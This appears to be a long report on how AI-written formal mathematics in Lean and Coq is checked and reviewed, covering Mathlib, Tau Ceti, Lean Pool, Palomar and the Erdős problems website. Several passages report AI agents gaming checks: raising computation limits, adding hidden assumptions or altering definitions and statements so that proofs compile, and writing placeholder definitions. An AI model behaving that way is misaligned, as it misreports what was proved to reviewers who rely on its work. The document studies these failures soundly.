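Tristan Stérin set up the Busy Beaver Challenge in 2022 as an open collaboration. Contributors wrote programs to recognise large families of machines that never halt. The project accepted a program only after another contributor had independently reproduced it with matching results and someone had written a proof in ordinary prose that the method was correct. This was a sensible way to use volunteers, but it at least doubled the work, and two people could still make the same mistake.

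In spring 2024 a contributor known only as mxdys released a proof in Coq that made these rules obsolete. It built on two years of the group's work and added new methods. The release surprised the others, who had thought it impractical to run through all the machines inside a proof assistant. The proof took about 13 hours to compile on a laptop, and later improvements cut this to 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

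The group did not have to know who mxdys was, whereas Deolalikar's claim about P and NP had attracted readers partly because of who he was. The theorem and its definitions are in a separate 121-line file, which people can read without knowing Coq. The proof takes up nearly 38,000 lines, which anyone who trusts Coq can leave to its kernel. It uses one additional standard axiom, that two functions are equal if they give equal results for every input. Coq specialists then joined the team to review the proof and make sure it did not exploit a bug in Coq.

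This proof is in one respect more complete than the Equational Theories Project, because the search through all the machines runs inside Coq and the result does not depend on an outside program to fill in the remaining cases.

### Which AI-generated work fits this model

Bolan and colleagues list the conditions they think helped their project succeed. The project had a clear goal with a numerical measure of progress, and people could work on small parts without understanding the others. The problems varied in difficulty and needed little advanced mathematics, so even a weak method settled some of them. Existing software worked on many of the problems, and the project welcomed new methods. It also had central places for discussion and code, and tools for exploring the graph. These are participants' impressions of a single success, so they cannot show which conditions were necessary.

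Comparison with other projects suggests that some of these conditions were not necessary. The Busy Beaver Challenge had no standard language or method at the start. Its contributors shared more than 20 code repositories in many programming languages, and many newcomers found its chat server overwhelming. The mathematics does not have to be easy either. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) describes an open project on a notoriously difficult theorem about breaking functions down into waves. The original paper was for specialists and left out steps that most volunteers could not have supplied, so its authors wrote a much more detailed version before the project opened. Using this version, 14 main contributors and 14 others finished the formalisation in about 13 months.

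All three projects had a fixed goal that a proof assistant could confirm, and parts that people could complete separately. Several of the other conditions mainly help attract volunteers and keep them oriented, so they probably matter less when AI does the work.

Some AI-generated work clearly fits. A 2026 contest asked for programs that could answer questions like those in the Equational Theories Project. The organisers' software wrote the formal statement for each answer, and the competing program had to return a proof that Lean accepted. *Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes an entry that relied mainly on conventional search, solved 199 of 200 problems and came sixth. Nobody had to read its proofs to score it. Narrower admissible sets for Polymath8 would also fit, as would formal proofs of conjectures that trusted people had stated in advance.

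In the Equational Theories Project, reading one short set of definitions was enough to understand what 22 million answers meant. The manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 fit this model less well. Even when a result comes with a formal proof, somebody has to read its statement and any new definitions behind it, and that reading helps little with the next result. Most software changes fit even less well, because they come without a complete statement of what the program should do.

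People can sometimes create the right conditions, as the Carleson project did by writing a detailed version of the proof. But specialists had to write that version, and most of the volunteers couldn't start until it was finished. If AI systems replaced the volunteers, someone would still have to decide exactly what to prove.

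## Mathlib: reviewing what a proof checker cannot judge

The Equational Theories Project could accept almost any proof that passed Lean's checks, because its questions were fixed in advance and people mostly wanted the answers. Mathlib, Lean's main library, collects mathematics for use in further proofs. In October 2025 it had about 230,000 theorems and 116,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically, from 650 contributors, according to Rothgang's *Growing mathlib*. It reached two million lines that month (van Doorn, *2 million*, 2025), or about 1.25 million without comments and blank lines.

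Lean checks every proof in Mathlib, but nothing enters the library without a maintainer's approval. Code that compiles can still be hard to build on, repeat what is already there, or take a lot of work to maintain.

### A definition that compiles and does harm

Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, had AI agents formalise Alexander Grothendieck's theorem that certain invariants of a space vanish in every degree above its dimension. Ilin and Nugent wrote the formal statement themselves, using only definitions already in Mathlib, and gave the agents a textbook proof to follow. The agents completed a proof of about 5,000 lines in nine days. One of the authors, a Mathlib expert, then spent a week reviewing it as if it were a contribution to a library.

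One of the agents' definitions gave a new name to the claim that a number n is less than the dimension of a space X, which can already be written in Mathlib as `n < topologicalKrullDim X`. Simp, a Lean command that simplifies a goal using facts from the library, depends on how the goal is written, so it may not detect the inequality behind the new name and may fail where it would otherwise have succeeded. Anyone who builds on the definition therefore has to keep unfolding it by hand.

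Other definitions were too narrow. The agents defined finitely generated subsheaves only for abelian groups, which was all this proof needed. Someone who later wants the same construction for rings must build another version, relate the two, and transfer every useful theorem. Ilin and Nugent think this is often harder than starting again. In their view, the agents designed only one of their 62 definitions properly. This is one expert's opinion of one project, but the faults are specific, and Lean accepted all of them.

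Duplication is easier to fix once somebody notices it. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a pull request that first reconstructed a result already in Mathlib. The version that maintainers accepted replaced the whole proof with one line that used the existing result. Reviewers also check names, because people rely on search to find results in a library this size.

Every addition also needs upkeep, which the community has to provide even if the contributor leaves after one pull request. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues explain in *Growing Mathlib* (2025) that a new version of Lean comes out each month and that contributors constantly rename, generalise and reorganise the library's contents. The largest such job, moving to Lean 4, meant converting about a million lines in ten months. It left more than 5,000 notes where a faithful translation had not been possible, and about 1,500 of them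 remained in 2025.

### From pull request to merge

Anyone can review a pull request, and the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* encourages contributors to find reviewers for their own work. People who have given useful reviews can join a recognised team of reviewers. When a member of this team thinks a pull request is ready, they notify the maintainers with a short command in a comment, and the maintainers make the final decision. Baanen and colleagues compare the arrangement to referees and editors at a journal.

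One estimate puts the number of Mathlib maintainers at around 30. Rothgang's October 2025 figures list 53 reviewers, 26 of whom were maintainers. Over the previous year, reviewers approved about a third of the merged pull requests before a maintainer merged them. This saves maintainers some work, but the other two-thirds reached them without a reviewer's approval.

After a maintainer approves a change, a bot called bors tests and merges it, so the main version of the library always compiles. A maintainer can also let a trusted author make a few final changes and then tell bors to merge. Mathlib therefore gives people more authority as others come to know their work, whereas participants in the Equational Theories Project needed to know very little about who had written a proof.

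Newcomers also learn to write good Lean code through review. This is part of the reason for spending an hour on a weak first contribution, since the next one should be better. Reviewers also hold regular meetings where they read code together and train people who might join them.

### Saving reviewers' time

Much of a reviewer's work is routine, and Mathlib automates as much of it as it can with linters. In 2025 it had 26 linters of its own, and 10 from other projects, that inspect code as the author writes it. Another 17 inspect finished definitions and theorems. Many enforce style rules such as line length, but some find mathematical problems. One warns when a proof never uses one of the theorem's assumptions, which often means that the theorem holds more generally. A prototype warns about subtraction of natural numbers, because Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 in that case, which beginners often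 forget.

Contributors see these warnings at once, without using anybody else's time. AI agents can follow such rules too. Lean limits how much computation it spends checking a piece of code, and one of Mathlib's linters flags attempts to raise the limit for a whole file. Ilin and Nugent's agents kept raising it, at one point to 12.8 million units, until one of the authors told them to make everything compile within the default. The agents then split the large proofs into smaller ones, which are also easier to maintain.

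For matters that need a person, Baanen and colleagues describe several aids:

- **Automatic summaries.** A script posts a comment on each pull request that lists renamed results and changes to the files it depends on, and updates the comment when the author changes the code.
- **Assignment by expertise.** Another script labels new mathematics by subject and suggests a reviewer, taking account of people's stated interests and how much they can take on. This was still experimental in 2025. The labels also show which subjects have too few reviewers.
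- **The triage dashboard.** GitHub shows when a pull request last changed, but a passing comment resets that date. The dashboard instead adds up how long each one has waited for review, and separates those waiting for a reviewer from those waiting for their author or for another change. It has a page for maintainers with only a few minutes to spare.

The summaries also show changes in technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder. A weekly report to the community's chat forum counts the known workarounds in the whole library. Baanen and colleagues warn that people tend to work on the debt that the report counts and may neglect the rest, such as some top-level folders that no longer make sense and some policies that exist only as unwritten habits. The community keeps a separate discussion where anyone can list such problems. Any automatic score for AI-written code would carry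 the same risk of neglect, because an agent can improve its score much faster than a group of volunteers can.

### The queue

On 16 September 2024, the *Mathlib review and triage dashboard* listed 1,065 open pull requests. Baanen and colleagues counted about 1,500 the following summer, and the Lean community's guide gave just under 2,000 in September 2025. These totals include unfinished work and changes that contributors still had to correct, so most were not waiting for a reviewer. The Mathlib Initiative, a philanthropic programme that supports the library, put the review backlog at about 300 pull requests in its *Roadmap*, with a median wait of around two weeks, and called the backlog the main constraint on Mathlib's growth.

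The Initiative planned to hire mathematicians as a professional editorial team, and aimed by September 2026 to answer 90% of review rounds within a week. A pull request usually goes through several rounds, so even at that speed it could take a month or more. In November 2026, *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) still described Mathlib's review as slow.

AI may account for some of the growth in the queue, but how much is unclear. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* found no figures over time, although maintainers report getting more spam. The number of open pull requests was already rising in 2024, when AI tools wrote Lean badly.

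### What AI-written pull requests changed

In a September policy proposal, Rothgang (2025) suggested that contributors should say when they had used AI, because people and AI make different mistakes and a reviewer needs to know which to look for. Bryan Gin-ge Chen, a maintainer, added that whether a contributor used AI also affects what feedback is useful to them. One participant objected that reviewers should judge only the quality of the code. Another warned that if disclosure counted against a pull request, people would have a reason to lie.

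The resulting policy allows AI but asks contributors to state which tools they used and how, and to understand and be able to vouch for everything they submit. Contributions from people who cannot do this may have "negative value to the community" because they leave the real work to others. The policy also says that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell far short of Mathlib's standards. Models have improved much since then, so this may already be out of date. The requirement to understand the code does not depend on how good the models are, but maintainers have to take an author's word that they understand it until the author's answers suggest otherwise.

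A discussion in February 2026 shows how much effort it takes to find out what an AI-written repository contains. In *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization*, Paris (2026) told the community about some 28,800 lines of Lean that a group of agents had written, and listed parts that might be useful. David Loeffler, a Mathlib reviewer, found that many of the results duplicated ones in the library. Others were only statements without proofs. One definition bore the name of a known identity but contained only `True`, with a comment where the formula should have been. Lean accepts such a definition because a definition isn't presented as a proof of anything.

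Paris replied that the repository also had 981 proved results and that the unproved statements were deliberate placeholders for later work. Johan Commelin, a maintainer speaking personally, answered that such code is so easy to generate that it is unclear why people should spend time reviewing it. Commelin argued that AI-generated code looks useful and polished whether or not it is, so other projects should first use it heavily and find its faults. This would move the burden of proof from Mathlib's reviewers to the people who want the code accepted, but it would also delay the addition of good AI-written code to Mathlib.

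Some groups already limit what they submit to Mathlib. The project behind *MathlibLemma* (2026) generated 1,506 lemmas with proofs that Lean accepted, but it tidied six by hand and submitted only those, because a bulk submission would have burdened volunteers. Maintainers merged three and rejected one as redundant, and the project did not pursue the other two. Six hand-picked lemmas are weak evidence of how maintainers would judge the remaining 1,500.

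Teaching through review also works less well when an AI system writes the code. Ilin and Nugent's agents made every specific change to the theorem statements that the expert had requested in review, even when this meant rewriting a lot of code. But they found almost no other cases of the same faults on their own, and their definitions did not noticeably improve. A reviewer would therefore have had to point out each problem individually.

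### Using AI to review

Reviewers could keep up more easily if AI did some of their work. In *botbaki*, Morrison (February 2026) invited people to try an AI reviewer that anyone could call by commenting on a Mathlib pull request. Users could say whether its review was good, and a separate process used their feedback to revise its instructions.

Sébastien Gouëzel, a mathematician, tried it on one pull request. It found two real mistakes, a misnamed lemma and a repeated command, and made two bad suggestions. One was to replace a use of simp with a more restricted form that Mathlib usually discourages. Gouëzel thought the result quite nice and worth investigating further. An experienced contributor would ignore the bad suggestions, but a newcomer might follow them, and a human reviewer would then have to ask the newcomer to undo the changes.

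Larger tests suggest that AI is better at comparing two versions than at deciding whether one is ready. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gave AI agents 500 versions of pull requests that Mathlib had accepted and 500 that compiled but were later revised or never merged. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, approved 92% of the accepted versions. It correctly rejected only 12% of the others and approved about 83% of them, so a maintainer could learn very little from its approval.

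Caldwell gave six models an easier task. Each scored the first and accepted versions of 218 contributions, without knowing there was another version to compare. The models gave the accepted version the higher score in 63.5% to 80.8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Rerunning a model changed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, had also helped choose the contributions, which may have inflated its result.

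These models could help authors improve a draft before a person reads it, when an occasional wrong verdict would do little harm. They were not reliable enough to decide what to merge. Stronger models may do better, but maintainers would need to test them on work that deserves rejection, because Codex looked excellent when judged only on the accepted versions.

### Whether AI work needs its own library

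Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, needed many results about elliptic curves that Mathlib did not yet have. In *sloplib* (Buzzard, 2026), he asked what would go wrong if AI wrote them badly in a separate copy of Mathlib and also maintained that copy. AI was already solving problems in Lean, but it could not work on much of modern number theory because Mathlib lacked the definitions needed even to state the problems. He knew that Mathlib's standards were very high but was unsure how much they had contributed to its success.

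Several people replied that AI tools depend on those standards. Anatole Dedecker doubted that AI could prove much without Mathlib's careful design, and expected it to struggle with definitions of its own. Joseph Myers pointed out that waste can multiply. If each layer of a theory is ten times as long as necessary and duplicates the ones below it, a proof that rests on three layers could be 1,000 times too long. Nobody in the discussion had measured this, and Buzzard suggested that enough money might pay for the extra computing. Others worried about Mathlib itself, since few people would want to spend months writing a good version of something AI had already done badly.

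The argument for strict review is strongest for definitions, because a bad definition affects everything built on it, while an ugly proof usually doesn't affect people who use the theorem. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* therefore proposes that people check the statements and not read the proofs. People disagree about how much time this would save. Buzzard thought that checking the important definitions would not take long, but Chris Henson, who works mainly on computer science, reported spending significant effort on any definition that AI had helped to write.

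How much a reader must check depends partly on what they want from the code. A reader can trust Ilin and Nugent's theorem without looking at any of the agents' 62 definitions, because its statement uses only Mathlib's. To build on the work, they would have to examine every definition they wanted to use. A separate library can therefore be a good place for finished results but a poor foundation for new ones.

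Morrison and Commelin had drafted a plan for such a library in late 2025, under the name merely-true. It would merge, without human review, any contribution that passed its checks and came from an account belonging to an identifiable person or organisation. Whenever Mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, merely-true would delete every file that no longer compiled and leave contributors to repair and restore them. They had not launched it by February 2026. Later that year the Lean FRO backed a more selective library, Tau Ceti, in which people choose the mathematics and AI reviewers judge each pull request.

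## Lean libraries written by AI: Tau Ceti, Lean Pool and Palomar

Morrison and Commelin planned but did not launch Merely-true, a library that would have let contributors rewrite or delete one another's work without review. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, which quotes the plan in full, objects that somebody would still have to settle disputes over whether a deletion was justified.

Three projects from 2026 keep more of the checks. Tau Ceti is a single integrated library, Lean Pool is an archive of independent projects, and Palomar is a registry of work that authors host elsewhere. AI can write the proofs in all three, so they differ mainly in the work they leave to people.

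### Tau Ceti: people plan, AI writes and reviews

The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are developing Tau Ceti with academic and industry groups. They want it to cover the foundations of each field, roughly what graduate students at a specialist conference would be expected to know. Ilin reports that Tau Ceti had about 1.46 million lines in September 2026.

People write the roadmaps, which are plans for formalising an area of mathematics, mostly in ordinary prose with a little Lean. Other people review changes to the roadmaps. People also write the rubrics that AI reviewers apply. AI agents do everything else. They write the Lean code, submit pull requests and respond to reviews. Someone who notices a fault in the code can report it, but leaves the repair to an agent.

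Each pull request must first pass the automatic checks, including a limit of 3,000 added lines. An AI reviewer then applies separate rubrics for matters such as correctness, reuse, generality and naming, and approves the change, requests revisions or blocks it. The rubrics include checks for mistranslated statements, for theorems that are true only because they have no content, and for authors who move a difficulty elsewhere without solving it, which Tau Ceti calls "pushing around the lump in the carpet".

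A weak rubric affects every review that uses it, so the developers have built prototypes for comparing reviews. Human and AI judges choose the better of two reviews, and their choices should show which models and rubrics work best. The developers have also built a system that starts a review whenever a pull request arrives, but they have switched it off for now. Contributors can run the same review themselves using their own AI subscriptions.

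Tau Ceti plans to have large contributors pay for AI review as well as for generating their code. The same pool would fund free review of small contributions. At Mathlib, volunteers have to review the code when someone submits a lot of it. Tau Ceti also submits nothing to Mathlib. Mathlib's contributors may take what they like and revise it, so Tau Ceti adds to Mathlib's review queue only when a person thinks something is worth the effort.

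### Lean Pool: an archive kept by agents

Lean Pool accepts completed formalisations of named, known results, whether people or AI wrote them. Ilin places it between Mathlib and merely-true, with linters and a language model's judgement replacing Mathlib's human review. On 21 September 2026 it held 211 projects and 3,228,485 lines of Lean. AI wrote the proofs in 102 projects, people wrote them in 70, and both wrote proofs in the other 39. One AI-written project, on the equations of fluid flow, made up a fifth of the archive.

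Agents search for finished formalisations and import them, shorten proofs, and repair projects when Lean or Mathlib changes. Maintainers oversee what gets merged. When the archive moved to Lean 4.34.0, 97 of 191 projects stopped compiling. Repair jobs succeeded for 95 of them, and further work by agents and maintainers got the whole archive to compile.

Some of those changes strengthened the hypotheses of supporting results, so those results cover fewer cases. Ilin notes that a successful build does not show that every statement still means what it did before the upgrade. People may therefore need to recheck statements after an agent repairs the code.

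A language model also reviewed submissions, and Ilin found 296 of its reports. The reports covered whether the formal statements matched the advertised results, as well as novelty, significance, sources and code quality. Most approved the submission. When a report called for changes, maintainers later merged some of the submissions and closed others. Nobody independently judged whether the verdicts were right.

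Ilin could compare 69 pairs of reports on the same pull request, and the verdicts matched in 37, just over half. Many of the disagreements could be due to revised code or a different model, as none of the pairs are known to concern the same version of the code. The models may also be inconsistent, since models in Caldwell's tests often changed their verdicts when rerun.

The original service sent the model a limited amount of text, so it could miss parts of a long project. Its median estimated price across 285 reports was $0.20. A redesigned version splits large submissions into portions, records which lines the model received, and combines the findings. The median estimate for its six priced reports was $89.03. At that price, reviewing all 211 projects once would cost nearly $19,000. Both medians are based on standard rates, not actual bills, and six reports are too few to establish a typical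 price.

The service had been switched off by the September count, so the newest projects may not have had this review. Ilin does not explain the pause, but lists the resource demands of large reviews among the paper's findings.

Ilin wrote only one page of the paper, and AI produced almost all of the rest, including much of the analysis. Anyone can check the paper's counts of projects and lines against public records. Its interpretation of those records needs more caution, especially its description of how well the archive's own agents work.

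### Palomar: a short file for readers

In *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new, Tao writes that a reader of a Lean repository has to establish that the proofs compile, that they don't cheat by adding axioms, and that the formal statements match the claims made for them. These checks are difficult for people who don't know Lean well. Palomar is meant to help, with backing from the Lean FRO and ICARM, an institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics. The Lean FRO dates Palomar's launch to August 2026.

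Authors submit a fixed version of their repository to Palomar with two main files. The first contains the theorem's statement and any definitions it needs, with `sorry` in place of the proof. A reader can check the claim by reading this file, which can have at most 1,000 lines. The second connects the same statement to the full proof, which may take up many more files. A program called Comparator confirms that the proof establishes exactly the statement in the first file and uses only permitted axioms. Palomar also runs independent kernels on the proof.

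An author could make the short file look innocent by importing a strange definition from elsewhere. Palomar therefore allows this file to import only from Lean, Mathlib, Tau Ceti and CSLib, a computer science library. It prominently flags imports from Tau Ceti or CSLib because they give the reader more to trust. The proof can use any fixed version of any library, since the kernels check it.

Authors also have to record where the result came from, how they used AI, and what review its meaning has had. An automated reviewer assesses whether the statement is faithful to its source, and Ilin reports that Palomar publishes this review alongside the mechanical check's result. According to Palomar's instructions, passing the mechanical check does not establish fidelity, novelty or significance. Because the records are separate, a reader can see that a proof is valid even if nobody competent has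 yet confirmed what it proves.

Palomar keeps each registered version unchanged, and authors who update their code must submit it again. Unlike in Lean Pool, a repair therefore cannot change a statement that somebody has checked. But old versions become harder to build on as Lean and Mathlib develop.

### Which definitions a person has to read

All three projects still depend on Lean statements being faithful to the intended mathematics, and AI can produce statements much faster than people can check them. *M2F* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) turned 479 pages of textbooks and research writing into 4,116 Lean declarations, with proofs, in about three weeks. The system accepted changes based on Lean's feedback alone. If each declaration took five minutes to check, one person would need 343 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, to check them all.

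But a reader who only wants to know what one theorem says can skip most of the declarations behind it. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, describe a tool that finds the ones that matter. Consider a small project that calls a number "round" if it is a multiple of 10:

| Item | What it says | What uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Main theorem | Every round number is even | |
| `round` | A number is round if it is a multiple of `base` | The statements of the main theorem and Lemma A |
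| `base` | 10 | The definition of `round` |
| Lemma A | half(n) + half(n) = n for every round n | The proof of the main theorem |
| `half` | n divided by 2, ignoring any remainder | The statement of Lemma A |
| Lemma B | 10k = 5k + 5k for every k | The proof of Lemma A |

If an agent mistakenly defines `half` as division by 3, Lemma A becomes false, so the kernel will not accept a proof of it. The agent may find another valid proof of the main theorem, but no mistake in `half` or the two lemmas can change the theorem's meaning, which is that every multiple of 10 is even.

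Suppose the agent sets `base` to 12 and adjusts the lemmas to match. The kernel accepts the proof, and the text of the main theorem is unchanged, but the theorem no longer applies to 10. A reader therefore has to check the main theorem, `round` and `base`, and can ignore the other three items.

The tool, Lean Compass, starts from the chosen theorem and follows its dependencies. It ignores anything a theorem uses only in its proof, but follows everything a definition uses, because a change inside a definition can change what the theorem means. It also lists every axiom in the project. Here it would leave three of the six items.

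Yanahama and Sannai tried it on six real projects:

| Project | Theorems | Average reduction | One theorem: items before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | 8 | 99% | 309 to 1 |
| Carleson's theorem | 9 | 96.2% | 1,963 to 5 |
| Brownian motion | 5 | 94.4% | 227 to 14 |
| Physics library | 5 | 69.0% | 196 to 94 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (selected milestones) | 6 | 59.8% | 23 to 16 |
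| Security of digital signatures | 5 | 27.3% | 45 to 22 |

The reduction is larger when more of the items behind a theorem are lemmas rather than definitions. In the prime number theorem example, only the theorem remains, because its statement uses no definitions from the project.

A reader's work depends on how many items are left, so the percentages can mislead. The signature theorems had the smallest reductions but left only 8 to 22 items each. One theorem in the Carleson project had a reduction of 88% and still left 105. These counts help explain why Buzzard and Henson disagreed about the effort of checking definitions. Buzzard expected that it would not take long, which fits the prime number theorem well. In a field with long chains of new definitions, Henson's experience is probably more typical. Yanahama and Sannai did not measure how long people took to read the remaining items.

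Lean Compass also treats Mathlib's definitions as correct and leaves them out. Even a definition that is correct by Mathlib's conventions may surprise a reader who does not know them.

### How well people and models judge fidelity

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 textbook statements into Lean. One statement was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation looked literal, but Mathlib gives every matrix an inverse, using the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the conditions without containing the identity, so the formal statement is false. Three human reviewers graded this translation 10, 5 and 2.

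The study counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced 198 translations that compiled, and 131 of them met this standard. Three people then reviewed the other 67 without seeing the models' grades. The majority judged 54 of these wrong and 13 faithful.

Zhang and colleagues also took a random sample of 59 translations from a different system, Harmonic's Aristotle. The automatic verdict agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 54. The reviewers judged two of the 46 accepted translations unfaithful and three of the 13 rejected ones faithful. With a sample this small, the true error rate among accepted translations could plausibly be as high as 14%. Pairs of reviewers agreed on only 76% to 91% of the sample, so the human majority is an imperfect standard too.

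Checking with a second model added little protection. Across all the systems, GPT-5.2 accepted 1,326 translations, and Gemini accepted 1,309 of those. The two models may miss the same errors.

Feedback from Lean's compiler raised the share of the agent's translations that compiled by 49 percentage points, but raised the share that the judges accepted by only 27. Some of the successes were misleading, since an agent can make an error message go away by changing what the theorem says.

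Newer models appear to make far fewer mistakes. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the statements translated by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own when it worked without tools. It rejected 54 of the newer models' translations that compiled. Zhang and colleagues had two stronger models examine those rejections, and the models classified only four as translation errors. They attributed most of the others to mistakes by GPT-5.2 and some to defective textbook statements. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly judging its own work.

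This is what one would expect when authors improve and the judge does not. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is then:

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

Suppose m and f are both 10%. If 30% of translations are wrong, 79% of the rejections are real errors. If only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8%, so a person would have to check about twelve rejections to find one real error. About one in 900 accepted translations would then be wrong, compared with one in 22 when 30% of translations are wrong. The actual error rate of the newer models is unknown, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen the statements in training.

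More structured instructions can help a model notice omissions. *FYAN* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 300 statements that experts had labelled, 150 as faithful and 150 as unfaithful. It compared asking the model for a single verdict with an audit in which the model matches each object, assumption and conclusion in the source with its counterpart in Lean, and an ordinary program calculates the verdict. If the source assumes x > 0 and x < 1 but the Lean version includes only x > 0, the program records an omission because the second assumption has no counterpart.

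The single verdict missed 27 of the 150 unfaithful statements, and the audit missed 19. The audit also rejected 39 faithful statements, while the single verdict rejected eight. Some audit runs produced no valid record, which makes its advantage in catching unfaithful statements less certain. If those runs count as acceptances, the audit missed 26.

Zhao and colleagues then rechecked all the labels by a stricter standard and moved 56 of the 150 "faithful" statements to the other group. Only eight of these were not equivalent to the source. Another 36 were equivalent, but a reader would need an argument to see it, and 12 depended on something that the source left unstated. In one of the 12, which experts had accepted, the Lean version assumed a finite-dimensional space. The exercise did not mention this, but its textbook assumed it throughout.

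In one clearer case, an exercise said that two permutations move no element in common, but the Lean version required every element to be moved by exactly one of them. No permutations satisfy both this requirement and another assumption in the exercise, so the theorem is vacuously true. Experts had labelled the Lean version faithful.

### Whether later work exposes a bad definition

If both people and models miss such faults, later use might reveal them. Tau Ceti's developers describe AI-written definitions as "a priori, untrustworthy" and expect trust to grow as people and AI systems prove more theorems with them. In Commelin and Paris (2026), Commelin argues for "battle-testing" AI-written code outside Mathlib with the same expectation. But Zhao and colleagues warn that once a library has accepted an unfaithful statement, later proofs can import it without anyone looking at it again.

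Whether people find a fault in a definition by using it depends on the fault and on how they use the definition. The false theorem about matrices would cause trouble at once, since nobody could prove it. The theorem about permutations is easy to prove because its assumptions contradict each other, so someone would notice the problem only when they tried to apply it to actual permutations.

The definition of round numbers with `base` set to 12 falls somewhere in between. An agent could prove many general facts about multiples of 12, such as that they are all even, without finding anything wrong. It would discover the mistake immediately if it tried to prove that 10 is round, or that this definition agrees with somebody else's. Tau Ceti's developers also hope to connect definitions to other parts of mathematics, which should provide more tests of this kind than adding theorems alone.

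A failed proof is a useful warning only if the agent does not hide it. In the discussion that Buzzard started, Shreyas Srinivas described asking Codex, running GPT-5.2, to formalise a well-known theorem about distributed computing. The agent added very strong assumptions to important lemmas. When Srinivas pointed this out, it moved the assumptions elsewhere or changed the definitions. Projects can prevent some of this by finalising the statements before the proof search begins, as Wang et al. and Zhao et al. do. Palomar's comparison of the statement with the finished proof serves the same purpose.

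Reuse by other projects does not show that a library's definitions are sound. Ilin cites an audit of research-level formalisations that found code matching Lean Pool's in more solutions than code matching any other repository it compared. The audit measured reuse, including copied code, but did not count faults that reuse had exposed. Lean Pool also contains a formalisation of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which Ilin and Nugent's agents proved, and one of the archive's maintainers has used it in a later project. But the theorem's statement uses none of the agents' own definitions, so applying the theorem does not test those definitions.

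## The Erdős problems website: sorting AI claims in public

Since 2025, volunteers on a website about Paul Erdős's mathematical problems have been publicly judging AI-written mathematics. As with the AI-written Lean libraries, they have to decide whether a formal statement is the right one. They also have to find out whether a result is new and whether it matters.

Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, some with cash prizes. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began listing them online in 2023 because he had trouble tracking which ones people had solved. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

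Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that "open" roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. The problem may be famous and very hard, or nobody may have thought about it for decades.

### From a comment to a solved problem

Bloom added a comment section in August 2025, where people now post solutions for others to check for errors. That November, Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company, posted progress on a problem about whole numbers with no repeated prime factor. Tao replied the same day that he had found a flaw, but van Doorn persuaded him that the argument was sound.

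AI solutions often go through several steps. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left university without a degree, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. Nobody could find an earlier proof. Barreto had Harmonic's Aristotle check the argument formally, and another forum member used ChatGPT to write up the result for people to read. Bloom maintains the entries, and Feng and colleagues sent him their results before publication so that he could update the site.

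Other public records are linked to the site. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures is an open library of formal statements. In December 2025, Alexeev reported in *Formalization of Erdős problems* that about 240 of the site's problems had a formal statement and 17 had a formal solution. Tao set up a community wiki to track what AI had contributed to each problem. Bloom has kept AI features off the site, which he wants to remain a "purely human benchmark", as he put it in *the-story-of-erdos-problem-1026* (Deleted User 968128, 2025).

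### Solutions that already existed

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems listed as open. GPT-5 had located these solutions in the existing literature. This was useful, but people who took the announcement to mean that GPT-5 had solved the problems itself were mistaken.

The same confusion arose again on Christmas morning, when Barreto posted a language model's solution to problem 333. He and Price believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully.

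People make this mistake too. In *Erdos 707* (Xu, 2025), Kim Morrison describes how two mathematicians disproved a conjecture with a $1,000 prize. While writing up their counterexample, they found a forgotten one that Marshall Hall had published in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

A public forum is a good place to check whether a result is new, because one reader who remembers the right paper can show that it is old. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the result is new. Checking the 2010 claim about P and NP benefited from many readers for a similar reason, because specialists each checked the part they knew.

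Feng and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, measured how much of this work a large AI effort creates. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent based on Gemini, on the 700 problems then listed as open. Aletheia's own checker kept 212 answers. Mathematicians judged 12 of these ambiguous and sorted the other 200 as follows:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Seriously flawed | 137 |
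| Correct, but for a misread or badly stated problem | 50 |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 8 |
| New solution to part of a problem | 3 |
| New solution to a whole problem | 2 |

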